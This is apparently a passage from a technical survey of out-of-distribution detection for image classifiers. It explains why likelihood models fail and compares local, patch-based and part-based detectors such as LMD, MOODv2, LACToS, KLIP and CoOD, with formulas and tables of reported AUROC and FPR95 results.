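Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the failure in RealNVP and Glow, two models of a different type that also compute likelihoods. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Training source | OOD images | RealNVP | Glow |
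|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 56.0% | 52.9% |

Models assign higher likelihood to simple images than to complicated ones, even when they were trained on the complicated ones. Reversing the sign of the score would not solve the problem. For a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, it would raise the AUROC on house numbers to 94% but lower it on faces to 44%.

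### The checkerboard mask

RealNVP and Glow are normalizing flows. A flow transforms an image, through a series of reversible layers, into an array of numbers z that should look like random noise from a bell curve. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the others. RealNVP chooses the pixels in many of its layers with a checkerboard mask, where V marks a visible pixel and H a hidden one:

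```
V H V H
H V H V
V H V H
H V H V
```

From the visible pixels, a small network computes a shift t and a scale s for each hidden pixel, which becomes:

y = (x_hidden + t) × exp(s)

The next layer swaps the visible and hidden positions. The log-likelihood of the whole image is the log-density of the final z plus the sum of all the scales:

log p(x) = log p(z) + Σ s

Training therefore favours large scales, but a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and values of z far from zero have a low density. Suppose a hidden pixel has the value 0.3 and s is 3, which multiplies the remainder by about 20. If the shift predicted from the visible neighbours is −0.3, the remainder is zero and the pixel adds 3 to the log-likelihood with no penalty. If the shift is −0.8, the remainder of −0.5 becomes about −10. If that value reached z unchanged, it would reduce the log-likelihood by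 about 50.

A flow thus gives an image a high likelihood when it predicts the hidden pixels accurately. With a checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel away from the border has visible pixels above, below and on both sides, and neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP only on images of clothing, and it still predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The scales were largest in the background and other patches of uniform colour.

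They then hid the top or bottom half of the image, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. The first layer predicted the missing half of a digit poorly, but the next two layers predicted it almost perfectly. No network trained on clothing could work out half a digit from the other half, so the first layer must have stored information about one half in the other, which later layers used.

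Two changes made both shortcuts harder to use. One was a mask that cycles through the four quarters of the image, so information about a quarter has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that quarter. The other was a bottleneck that forces the small network to compress its input. With either change, the flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, but the flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

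The researchers also proved that training for high likelihood does not determine which images a model will reject. For any model with bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, another model gives the training images the same likelihoods but also gives the OOD images high ones. Which of these two models training produces depends on the design of the network.

### Subtracting what neighbouring pixels explain

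Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Shaken, and Stirred*, found the same reliance on neighbouring pixels in PixelCNN++. They took a model trained on CIFAR-10 and removed its innermost layers, which relate distant parts of the image. The likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs changed noticeably, but the likelihood of house-number images hardly changed. The model had learned some long-range structure, but local predictions dominated the total likelihood.

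Their remedy compares the image with a copy x′ that keeps most neighbouring pixels together but changes the overall layout:

log p_LR(x) = log p(x) − log p(x′)

Easily predicted local detail contributes about equally to both terms and mostly cancels out. For a model trained on faces, turning a face upside down lowered the face's likelihood because the eyes now came below the nose. Turning a traffic sign upside down made almost no difference.

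One copy is not enough, since some familiar images are symmetrical. An upside-down 0 or 8 still looks like a digit. The researchers therefore add up the differences over several copies:

S(x) = Σ_k [ log p(x) − log p(x′_k) ]

"Stirring" uses seven copies: three rotations, a mirror image, and three rotations of the mirror image. "Shaking" uses nine, made by swapping the two halves of the image or rearranging its four quarters so that no piece stays in place. Neither requires retraining. Before computing the score, the detector rejects any image whose ordinary log-likelihood is more than three median absolute deviations below the training median. Without this filter, stirring had an AUROC as low as 55% on greyscale noise.

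Umapathi and colleagues tested five models of greyscale images and six of colour images. Relative to plain likelihood, stirring raised average AUROC by about 14% for the greyscale models and 57% for the colour models, while shaking raised it by about 14% and 47%. On the two hardest pairs in the earlier table, stirring reached an AUROC of 98% for clothing against digits and 94% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

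Nearly all of these are far-OOD tests, with pairs such as faces and traffic signs. Stirring did worst, at about 82%, when the training images were handwritten letters and the OOD images were digits, some of which look like letters, such as 0 and O or 5 and S.

Larger patches usually worked better. Cutting the image into sixteen squares gave lower AUROCs than cutting it into four strips, by up to about 15% for a model trained on classroom scenes. The researchers suggest that small patches cut through objects inconsistently from one image to the next. The seams may also matter, because a copy cut into smaller patches loses more of the local smoothness that the subtraction is supposed to cancel. Of the 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels in a 32 by 32 image, cutting it into quarters separates 64, or 3%, and cutting it into sixteen squares separates 192, or 10%.

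An older correction, Input Complexity, compresses the image with a compressor such as PNG and uses the file size to adjust for how simple the image is. It takes 4.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 14.1 for stirring and 18.0 for shaking. With the best of three compressors, it did about 2% better on average than shaking on colour images and 5% worse than stirring. But file size is an imperfect guide to likelihood. Images of a single colour all compressed to nearly the same size, while their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour.

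### Erasing the centre

Xing, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning by Erasing*, erase the central 16-by-16-pixel square of a 32-by-32 image and predict only that square from the remaining border. They chose the centre because it usually contains the object.

How hard the patch is to predict is a matter of conditional entropy. If A is the border and B the patch, the conditional entropy is:

H(B|A) = −E[log₂ P(B|A)]

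It is zero if the border determines the patch completely, and it grows as more different patches become plausible. For a single image with border x_r and erased pixels x_i, the method computes the average cost per erased pixel:

L_e = −(1/N) Σ_i log₂ P(x_i | x_r)

Here N is the number of erased pixels. If the model assigns a probability of 1/2 to every correct value, the loss is one bit per pixel. If the probability is 1/16, the loss is four bits per pixel.

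The second model is a small convolutional network. During training it must also reproduce the border, which prevents it from discarding information it needs for the prediction. The researchers trained it once, on ImageNet, and used it unchanged for five ID datasets. Setting up the detector for a new dataset only requires recording the distribution of L_e over that dataset's images.

The detector does not judge images one at a time. It takes a group of test images, estimates the distribution of their costs, and flags the whole group if this differs too much from the ID distribution. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A group can therefore be suspicious because its patches are too easy to predict, which avoids the main failure of plain likelihood. These are some of the AUROCs:

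| ID images | OOD images | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | 64.1% |

In the near-OOD test in the last row, ten images together were not enough for reliable detection, apparently because the centre of an unfamiliar animal is about as predictable as the centre of a familiar one. The position of the erased patch also mattered. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and faces as the OOD set, erasing the centre gave 99.9%, compared with about 59% for a corner or a side.

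Judging images in groups could suit the operator of the ageing camera, but not a phone app that receives one photograph of a sofa. DisCoPatch avoids this problem by forming a group from patches of a single image ("Scoring patches, object parts and backgrounds").

### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, train one on ID images and use it to fill in missing parts of a test image. Their method, LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), has four steps:

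1. Divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and hide every other square, as on a chessboard.
2. Fill the hidden squares with noise and remove it step by step. At each step, replace the visible squares with the original pixels plus a matching amount of noise, so that the new content has to fit them.
3. Measure the difference between the original and the completed image.
4. Repeat this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and take the median.

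The measure is LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a trained network and approximates how different they look to people. With the sign reversed so that familiar images score higher, the score is:

S(x) = −median_i LPIPS(x, x′_i)

The model should closely restore the missing part of a familiar image, but fill in an unfamiliar one with content resembling its training images, which will not match the original.

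If the squares are too small, the model can restore almost any image, but if they are too large, it can turn even a familiar image into a different one. This chessboard is coarser than RealNVP's, but on a CIFAR image each square measures only 4 by 4 pixels, so no hidden pixel is more than two pixels from a visible one. On a 256 by 256 image, the squares measure 32 by 32 pixels and the distance can reach 16, so local smoothness should help the model less on large images.

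LMD had a higher average AUROC than seven other detectors that use no class labels, and ranked first on five pairs of datasets. Its largest lead, about 10%, was on CIFAR-100 against house numbers. With faces as the ID images and ImageNet photographs as the OOD images, it reached 99.1% from a single reconstruction. This test was small, with 100 images from each source, and easy, because the two sources look very little alike.

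Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, object to measuring how similar an image and its reconstruction look. A familiar photograph with unusual details can differ visibly from its reconstruction, while an unfamiliar one made of common textures can be reconstructed almost unchanged. Their method, DDR, adds noise to the whole image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and gives both the original and the reconstruction to the classifier. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare their features, and also compares their energy scores.

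DDR thus uses the classifier, which LMD does not, as well as a second model. Fang and colleagues report better results on ImageNet than earlier detectors, whether or not those detectors used a diffusion model. The comparison also makes the score depend on which features the classifier has learned. If a novel object and its reconstruction activate the same features, DDR will not detect the difference.

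### Masking during pretraining

*MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction only during training. The network, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, first learns to fill in randomly hidden patches (masked image modelling) and then learns to classify. At test time it receives the complete image, and the detector computes the ViM score from its features and logits, without a reconstruction error or a second model. Any benefit of predicting from context therefore has to come through the features.

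The researchers compared masked image modelling with other pretraining tasks. One was ordinary classification, and another was contrastive learning, here represented by MoCo v3 and DINOv2. BEiT and BEiTv2 are two versions of masked image modelling. The table gives AUROC with ImageNet as the ID data, averaged over four OOD collections:

| Pretraining | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | ViM | Best of eight scores |
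|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 76.77% | 65.85% | 77.65% | 81.38% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.94% | 65.57% | 72.07% | 81.28% |
| DINOv2 | 51.83% | 65.21% | 61.32% | 67.60% |
| BEiT | 89.00% | 89.85% | 95.68% | 95.68% |
| BEiTv2 | 88.83% | 90.42% | 95.42% | 95.42% |

MOODv2 is BEiT combined with ViM. It beats the best result from classification pretraining by 14.30 percentage points. Its FPR95 is 20.22%, compared with 65.15% for the best earlier detector on the classification-pretrained network.

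Li and colleagues report that all five networks have the same architecture, ViT-B/16, and were trained on the same two datasets, first ImageNet-21k and then the thousand classes of ImageNet. If so, neither network size nor pretraining data explains the 14.30-point gain. Other parts of the training recipe could still explain it, because the five methods differ in more than whether they hide patches. DINOv2's near-chance softmax result also suggests that its classifier may not have been trained well. A stricter test would keep the rest of the recipe fixed and vary only the masking.

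On CIFAR-10, most of the performance comes from the pretrained network. MOODv2 reaches 99.98%, but classification pretraining with the same scoring method reaches 99.63%, and DINOv2 matches MOODv2. The contributions are easier to see on Puzzle-AE's task of telling one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine. Puzzle-AE, which had no pretraining, reached an AUROC of 72.47%. A transformer pretrained on classification reached 94.64% with the Mahalanobis distance, and MOODv2 reached 98.20%. Pretraining on a large dataset, together with the change of network and scoring method, raised the AUROC by about 22 points, and the change to MOODv2 added fewer than four.

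Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar benefit without changing the prediction task. They trained a flow on image features instead of pixels, taking the features from an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AUROC on house numbers rose from 6.0% to 73.3%.

Another difficulty is that large pretraining datasets may contain the supposedly novel classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detection becomes almost trivial if the network has seen similar images before, and they chose OOD collections that they consider unlikely to overlap with ImageNet-21k. Some overlap still seems possible for one of these collections, iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals.

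### Anomalies confined to a small region

Two methods from 2026 use diffusion models to find a small anomaly in an otherwise normal image, such as a tumour in a scan. Both test whether a model can recognise that one part of an image does not fit the rest. This differs from novel-class detection for a classifier, because the task has no known classes and no classifier whose mistakes the detector must catch.

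*LACToS* (Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a region is typical of what could appear in its place. A single pixel is a poor unit for this because its neighbours nearly determine its value, so a pixel inside a tumour looks normal when the surrounding tumour is visible. LACToS therefore groups similar adjacent pixels into superpixels. In one example, it divides a 256-by-256 image into about 2,600 superpixels of some 25 pixels each.

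For superpixel k, let q_k be the distribution of pixel values that the model expects there, and n_k the number of pixels. The anomaly score, which is higher for stranger regions, is:

A_k = | −(1/n_k) Σ_j log q_k(x_j) − H(q_k) |

The first term is the average surprise of the actual pixels, and H(q_k) is the average surprise expected under the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts 80% dark and 20% light pixels, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. A region of 20 dark and 5 light pixels also has an average surprise of 0.72 bits, so its score is zero. With 5 dark and 20 light pixels, the average surprise is 1.92 and the score is 1.20. If all 25 pixels are dark, the average surprise is only 0.32, but the score is 0.40 because the region is more predictable than the model's probabilities imply.

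The formula treats the pixels of a superpixel as independent, so shuffling them leaves the score unchanged. Spatial structure affects the score through q_k, which depends on the superpixel's surroundings, and through features from a pretrained ResNet that LACToS adds to the colours.

LACToS adds noise to the whole image, uses the diffusion model to produce several clean versions, and estimates every q_k from that same set. This avoids hiding and predicting each superpixel separately, which would take thousands of runs. The noise has to be strong enough to remove the anomaly but weak enough to preserve its surroundings.

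Hong and colleagues compared LACToS with six methods designed mainly for industrial defects. AUROC here compares pixels, not images. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over thresholds:

| Images and anomalies | AUROC, LACToS | AUROC, best other | Average precision, LACToS | Average precision, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans, synthetic tumours | 96.20% | 97.07% | 43.18% | 31.59% |
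| Faces, scars and prosthetics | 85.15% | 84.91% | 11.77% | 7.98% |
| X-rayed luggage, scissors | 96.07% | 96.40% | 5.68% | 5.45% |

A method can have an AUROC of 96% but an average precision below 6% because scissors occupy so few pixels that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. Specialised methods can still do better on industrial products, which look nearly identical when they have no defects.

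*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, May 2026) presents a method that works while a computer is still reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements, such as a CT scan taken from only 24 angles. A diffusion model trained on healthy scans fills in what the measurements don't determine. At each step, the measurements pull the image away from what the model would have produced alone. A tumour should require a stronger pull than healthy tissue.

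KLIP adds up the squared strength of this pull, which estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of images that fit the measurements and the model's original distribution. It does so separately for each block B of the image and only between times t₀ and t₁ of the denoising process:

KLIP(B) = ½ ∫ E‖g(t) s(x, y; t)|_B‖² dt

Here s is the influence of the measurements y on the image x, g(t) weights each time t, and the integral runs from t₀ to t₁. Using blocks keeps a small anomaly from being averaged out over the whole image. The time window matters because diffusion models form large shapes early and fine details late.

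Kheirandish and colleagues tested the two restrictions on 100 healthy scans and copies of them with synthetic tumours. The table gives AUROC for telling which scans contain a tumour and for locating it:

| Version | Which scans | Where in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 60% | 86% |
| Blocks only | 65% | 91% |
| Time window only | 78% | 81% |
| Both (KLIP) | 78% | 88% |

They had chosen the block size and time window on scans with artificial stars instead of tumours. Choosing them on the tumour scans would have raised KLIP's results to 87% and 92%, but a designer can't do that without knowing what anomaly to expect.

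## Scoring patches, object parts and backgrounds

A detector that averages over a whole image can miss a small anomaly. One remedy is to score each location separately and then choose how to combine the scores. A convolutional classifier makes the first step easy because its final layer can score each of the 49 positions. Other detectors cut the image into patches and run a network on each patch, or look for named parts of an object.

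The rule for combining the scores matters as much as the scores themselves. Suppose a detector gives each of 49 patches a strangeness score, so that higher means less familiar, and an ordinary patch scores about 1. The table compares three invented images:

| Image | Patch scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object in one patch | 48 at 1, one at 10 | 1.18 | 10 |
| Familiar scene in unusual light | 49 at 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
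| Familiar scene with a watermark | 48 at 1, one at 11 | 1.20 | 11 |

Using the mean ranks the unfamiliar image as the least strange of the three. Using the maximum detects the unfamiliar object but ranks the watermark as even stranger. Averaging only the five highest scores has the same problem, giving 2.8 for the object and 3.0 for the watermark. Any rule that ignores what the patches show and treats higher scores as stranger must rank the watermark above the object.

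The maximum also gives every familiar image 49 chances to cause a false alarm. If 1% of familiar patches exceed the threshold, independently of each other, then 1 − 0.99⁴⁹ = 39% of familiar images contain at least one of them. To accept 95% of familiar images, the threshold must be so high that only about one familiar patch in a thousand exceeds it. (Neighbouring patches in real photographs resemble each other, so the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer images.)

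A detector can avoid this trade-off only with more information about each patch, such as whether it belongs to the object or the background.

### Backgrounds as examples of the unfamiliar

Ye and colleagues use the backgrounds of training photographs as stand-ins for OOD images. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a convolutional classifier as usual.
2. For each training image, apply the final layer and softmax to the feature vector z_j at every position j.
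3. Treat a position as background if the probability of the correct class there is below a threshold δ.
4. Train the network further, with a penalty on long background vectors.

The loss in the last step is:

L = L_class + λ (1/|B|) Σ_j max(‖z_j‖ − μ, 0)

L_class is the usual classification loss, B is the set of background vectors and λ is 1. For ImageNet, μ is 3, so a background vector of length 5 adds 2 to the sum and one of length 2 adds nothing. Because GAP averages over positions, shortening the vectors for branches and flowers lowers the logits of images that mostly show them.

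The threshold δ is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each value is the probability of picking the correct class by uniform random guessing. "Background" therefore means any position where the classifier does worse than random guessing, which can include a part of the object that resembles another class.

No local scoring takes place at test time, when the detector computes a standard permutation-invariant score. The method retrains the classifier but adds no second model. The table gives average FPR95 before and after the extra training, for a ResNet-34 on the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100:

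| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 40.95% → 19.77% | 78.29% → 48.37% | 68.28% → 41.60% |
| Energy | 26.69% → 15.83% | 69.41% → 35.20% | 59.85% → 33.36% |
| Energy with ReAct | 27.76% → 15.35% | 50.56% → 34.82% | 44.06% → 31.83% |
| FeatureNorm | 29.76% → 20.81% | 59.60% → 41.07% | 60.39% → 46.81% |

Every score improved on every dataset. TagFog, a competing method that trains on artificial OOD images, did better on CIFAR-10 (11.17%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (45.28%) and ImageNet-100 (33.50%).

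Ye and colleagues point out that their method compares best with other detectors on SUN and Places, scene collections whose backgrounds resemble those in ImageNet. The gains over ReAct alone fit this explanation less well. FPR95 fell by 22 points on SUN and 10 on Places, but also by 21 on Textures, whose close-ups have no comparable background. On iNaturalist it rose from 30.60% to 34.62%, although photographs of plants and animals should share a lot of foliage with the training images. The penalty may therefore reduce the response to unfamiliar content whether or not it looks like a background.

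### Removing the object

In the earlier paper *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters to find the object. They started from the same observation about backgrounds. Their classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, labelled pictures of the sea "ship" with an average confidence of about 60%, even when there was no ship. They therefore made artificial OOD images by removing the ship and keeping the sea.

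The KIRBY method computes a class activation map for each training image and erases the positions where the map is at least 0.3. An inpainting algorithm then fills the gap from the surrounding pixels. Because inpainting can leave visible traces, in half the cases KIRBY instead uses a small crop from the part of the image farthest from the gap. A small second network, attached to the unchanged classifier, learns to tell the original images from the altered ones. At test time, this network scores the complete image, whereas the activation-map masking in "Shuffling, cropping and masking the image" alters each test image.

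Kim and colleagues added these steps one at a time. The first row below shows a control that erased a random area covering between a quarter and half of the image. The figures are average AUROCs for a WideResNet:

| Artificial OOD images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random area erased | 95.16% | 88.10% | 83.35% |
| Object erased | 95.30% | 88.81% | 84.28% |
| Object erased, gap filled | 96.33% | 90.07% | 87.76% |
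| The same, plus distant crops | 97.03% | 92.31% | 89.50% |

Locating the object added less than one point on each dataset. Filling the erased area added between one and 3.5 points, perhaps because a blank area is so easy to recognise that the second network learns little else. The control left its erased areas blank, so the position of the erased area might matter more when it is filled.

The complete method did better on average than the post-hoc detectors it was compared with. The best of these on the same network had AUROCs of 93.89% on CIFAR-10, 86.10% on CIFAR-100 and 85.49% on STL-10. A version of KIRBY whose second network only separates ID from OOD images did better still on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with FPR95s of 9.37% and 26.71%. Scenes were still difficult for this version, which accepted 72.72% of the Places images as ID when CIFAR-100 was the training set.

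### A separate output for the background

Both methods treat backgrounds as something the classifier should ignore or reject. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features* (2024, first appeared in 2023), Ding and Pang instead give the background its own output. They use activation maps to label every pixel of a training image as either the image's class or background, then train a convolutional network to predict these labels, with one output for each of the K known classes and one for the background.

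To turn this pixel-by-pixel network into an image classifier, they replace the step that enlarges its feature maps with GAP. The weights stay the same. An image then gets K class logits and a background logit, which is the average of the background scores at all positions. The detector divides the background logit by 2.5 and adds it to an existing OOD score, such as energy. (For scores based on softmax probabilities, it uses the logarithm of the background logit.)

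These are some of the FPR95s for a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k:

| Training source | OOD images | Energy | Background logit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.98% | 38.16% | 19.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 25.42% | 4.40% | 6.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 8.72% | 0.04% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.34% | 89.24% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places | 74.75% | 26.55% | 48.87% |
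| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 39.17% | 0.53% | 7.11% |

The background logit works very well on images without a prominent object. On scenes and textures, it does better alone than combined with energy. It is nearly useless when CIFAR-100 is the training set and CIFAR-10 is the OOD set, because both were drawn from the same larger collection and have similar backgrounds. A new breed of dog on an ordinary lawn would presumably be hard to detect for the same reason.

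The combination still improves on energy by ten points in that test. The new training also changes the class logits, so some of the gain may come from a better classifier rather than from the background output. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only slightly, from 85.94% to 86.17%.

Backgrounds that occur mainly with one class can also mislead a classifier about familiar objects ("Where the detectors fail").

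### Checking a label against local evidence

A detector can also compare the label the network assigns to an image with the evidence at each location. In *Utilizing Patch-level Category Activation Patterns for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (2020), Oza and Patel noticed that evidence for a correct label usually concentrates on the object, while evidence for a wrong label on a novel object tends to spread over the image. One of their examples is a rotary telephone that a network labelled "doorknob" with a score of at least 90%.

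The researchers train three networks together. An ordinary convolutional classifier predicts the label. A BagNet, a convolutional network whose outputs each depend on only a small patch, produces a map of local scores for every class. The third network receives the classifier's features and the BagNet's map for the predicted class, and classifies the pair as matched or mismatched. To create mismatched pairs for training, the researchers combine the features of one image with the map from an image of another class, such as the features of a doorknob with the "doorknob" map from a picture of a ring.

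The third network receives the map with its positions intact, so it can use the arrangement of the evidence. The overall level of the scores may be enough, though, because a "doorknob" map from a picture of a ring probably also has lower scores overall. With VGG-16 as the classifier, AUROC was 97.2% on bird species and 82.7% on dog breeds, compared with 93.1% and 76.6% for the penultimate-layer scores of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. The bird test used 100 species as known classes and 100 others as novel ones, so 97.2% is a rather strong near-OOD result.

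*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2023) trains a second network to produce a heatmap directly from the features of a fixed classifier. The network learns to output a blank map for ID images and a bright one for OOD images. The map's brightness is the OOD score, and the map also shows users which region appears OOD.

### Unfamiliar parts

Patches are arbitrary squares, and a single one is easily affected by noise. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose averaging over parts of an object, such as the handle of a cup, instead of over single patches or the whole image. Suppose a bird's wing covers six of the 49 patches, each with a strangeness of 3, while the others score 1. The whole-image mean is 1.24, barely above the watermarked scene's 1.20, and scoring by the maximum puts the watermark far above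 the wing. Averaging within regions ranks the wing higher, since the wing averages 3 and the watermark's region averages only 1.5 if it is a background area of 20 patches.

Their detector, CoOD, relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from captioned photographs to give an image and its description similar vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. CoOD needs no further training and works as follows:

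1. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, usually about four. For "bucket" they are body, handle, rim and base.
2. An activation map locates the object, and CoOD enlarges that region.
3. Further maps locate the parts. They compete with each other and with the background, so that each position belongs mainly to one part.
4. CoOD blurs everything outside a part and computes the features of what remains.

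The Component Shift Score measures whether the parts look right. For an image x it is:

S_part(x) = max_y p(y | x) × (1/n_y) Σ_c p(c | x_yc)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of class y, n_y is the number of parts in that class, and p(c | x_yc) is the probability that the region assigned to part c shows that part. One of the paper's examples is a blue grosbeak, which looks much like the indigo bunting, a known class, but has orange on its wings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP gives "indigo bunting" a probability of 0.8. If the part probability is 0.9 for each of the four parts (head, beak, wings and tail), the score is 0.72. If it is instead 0.2 for the wings and 0.8 for the tail, the score is 0.56.

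### Familiar parts in the wrong place

A cup with its handle inside has only familiar parts, so the first score may miss it. The Compositional Consistency Score compares the positions of the parts with those in training images. CoOD picks the four patches that best represent each part and matches them one to one with similar patches in a reference image. It then finds the affine transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting) that best maps one set of positions onto the other. The references are a varied 1% of the training images, and CoOD keeps the one that leaves the smallest misfit. The score is:

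S_place(x) = max_y (1/m) Σ exp(−d²) × s

The sum runs over the m matched pairs of patches. For each pair, s is the similarity of their features and d is the distance that remains after the transformation. A pair with similarity 0.9 contributes 0.9 if it lines up exactly, 0.33 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Moving or turning the whole cup does not change the score, but moving only its handle lowers it.

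This score directly uses the arrangement of distant positions, so shuffling the patches would change it but not channel maxima or Gram matrices. The final OOD score is S_part + α S_place, with α = 0.5 for broad classes and 0.2 for similar species.

### What parts and arrangement contribute

Liu and colleagues tested CoOD on novel classes and on familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements. They also tested a fast version, CoOD-F, which compares the names of the parts with the features of the whole image. It doesn't locate any parts and has no arrangement score. MCM, the baseline, applies maximum softmax probability to CLIP. These are the FPR95s without any extra training of CLIP:

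| Test | MCM | CoOD-F | CoOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet against scenes, textures and nature photographs | 37.6% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet against three harder collections | 78.8% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| Known against novel bird species | 73.0% | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Similar ImageNet classes with different arrangements | 78.0% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Generated objects with a misplaced part | 95.5% | 58.0% | 46.4% |

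In the first three rows, most of the improvement comes from the names of the parts. Finding the parts in the image adds nothing on the ImageNet test in the first row, and on birds it adds nine points to a gain of 41. Another test on birds varied the number of parts. Using one part lowered FPR95 from 73.0% to 18.7%, using four gave the best result, 15.8%, and using twelve gave 21.3%.

The last two rows test arrangement. For the first, the researchers grouped ImageNet classes with similar parts, such as unicycles, tricycles and mountain bikes, and treated each class in turn as the only known one. On this test, CoOD did better than the baseline and CoOD-F did worse, so locating the parts or checking their arrangement must have helped. But CoOD still accepted two thirds of the OOD images.

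For the other test, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures of objects with one part in an impossible position. They made the ID versions from the same starting noise, with the part in its normal place, and removed pictures whose parts had changed too much. CoOD had an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 54.5% for MCM. CoOD-F does not measure how parts are arranged but still reached 81.1%, which suggests that the misplaced parts also changed the overall look of the objects.

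An ablation compared the two scores on 54 ImageNet classes with clearly separable parts, though the out-of-distribution images came from ordinary novel classes. FPR95 was 24.0% for the baseline, 14.3% with the part score, 14.2% with the arrangement score and 9.7% with both, so each score evidently detects some images that the other misses.

Both CLIP versions in these experiments, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, are vision transformers, so the results are not evidence about convolutional classifiers. The part score would be hard to use with a convolutional classifier because it needs a text encoder to recognise parts such as "handle" or "rim". CoOD also inserts a summary of each part as an extra input to the transformer, a step with no direct equivalent in a convolutional network. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the part names with clusters of similar image regions, though this version still used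 CLIP's features. FPR95 rose by 1.8 points on the 54 ImageNet classes and by 9.5 points on birds.

The arrangement score looks easier to transfer because it needs only feature vectors at known positions, but a seven-by-seven grid would locate the parts only coarsely. The simplest option for an existing convolutional classifier would be to run CoOD beside it as a second model. However, the full version is slow, processing about 1.5 images per second on a fast graphics card, compared with 85 for CoOD-F and 89 for MCM.

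### Patches from one image as a batch

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) also scores patches, but without using class labels or object parts. Its detector is a small convolutional network, separate from the classifier, that learns to distinguish real patches of training photographs from artificial ones.

The artificial patches come from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, and can also generate new pictures from random codes. Rebuilt patches tend to be blurry, while generated ones often have the wrong amount of fine detail, so the detector has to learn both limits of the normal range. Meanwhile, the autoencoder trains to produce patches that the detector classifies as real, which gradually makes them more realistic.

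At test time, the detector cuts 64 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels from a 256-by-256 image, scores each one and takes the mean. This would normally hide a single strange patch. But the patches also affect each other's scores, through batch normalisation. For each channel, this operation converts a value x into:

y = γ (x − m) / s + β

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, the group of inputs that the network processes together, and γ and β are learned constants. At test time, most networks replace m and s with averages stored during training, but DisCoPatch still computes them from the current batch.

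Suppose an ordinary photograph has fine detail in only one of four patches, and a channel that detects such detail gives 0, 0, 0 and 8. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46, so the normalised values, before γ and β, are −0.58 three times and 1.73. A noisy photograph has detail everywhere and might give 5, 7, 5 and 7, which become −1, 1, −1 and 1. Normalisation removes the overall level but keeps the contrast between patches, and each patch's normalised value depends on the other patches. Caetano and colleagues leave a layer-by-layer explanation of the effect to future work.

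DisCoPatch measured how strongly its network depends on the batch, using whole images instead of patches. With stored averages, AUROC on near-OOD images was 38.4%, worse than chance. With statistics from the current batch, it was 64.9% for one image at a time, 90.2% for batches of 16 and 99.3% for batches of 64. These batches contained either only ID or only OOD images, which nobody can guarantee in practice. A mixed batch would blend the two sets of statistics. DisCoPatch builds its batches from patches of one image because these always have the same source.

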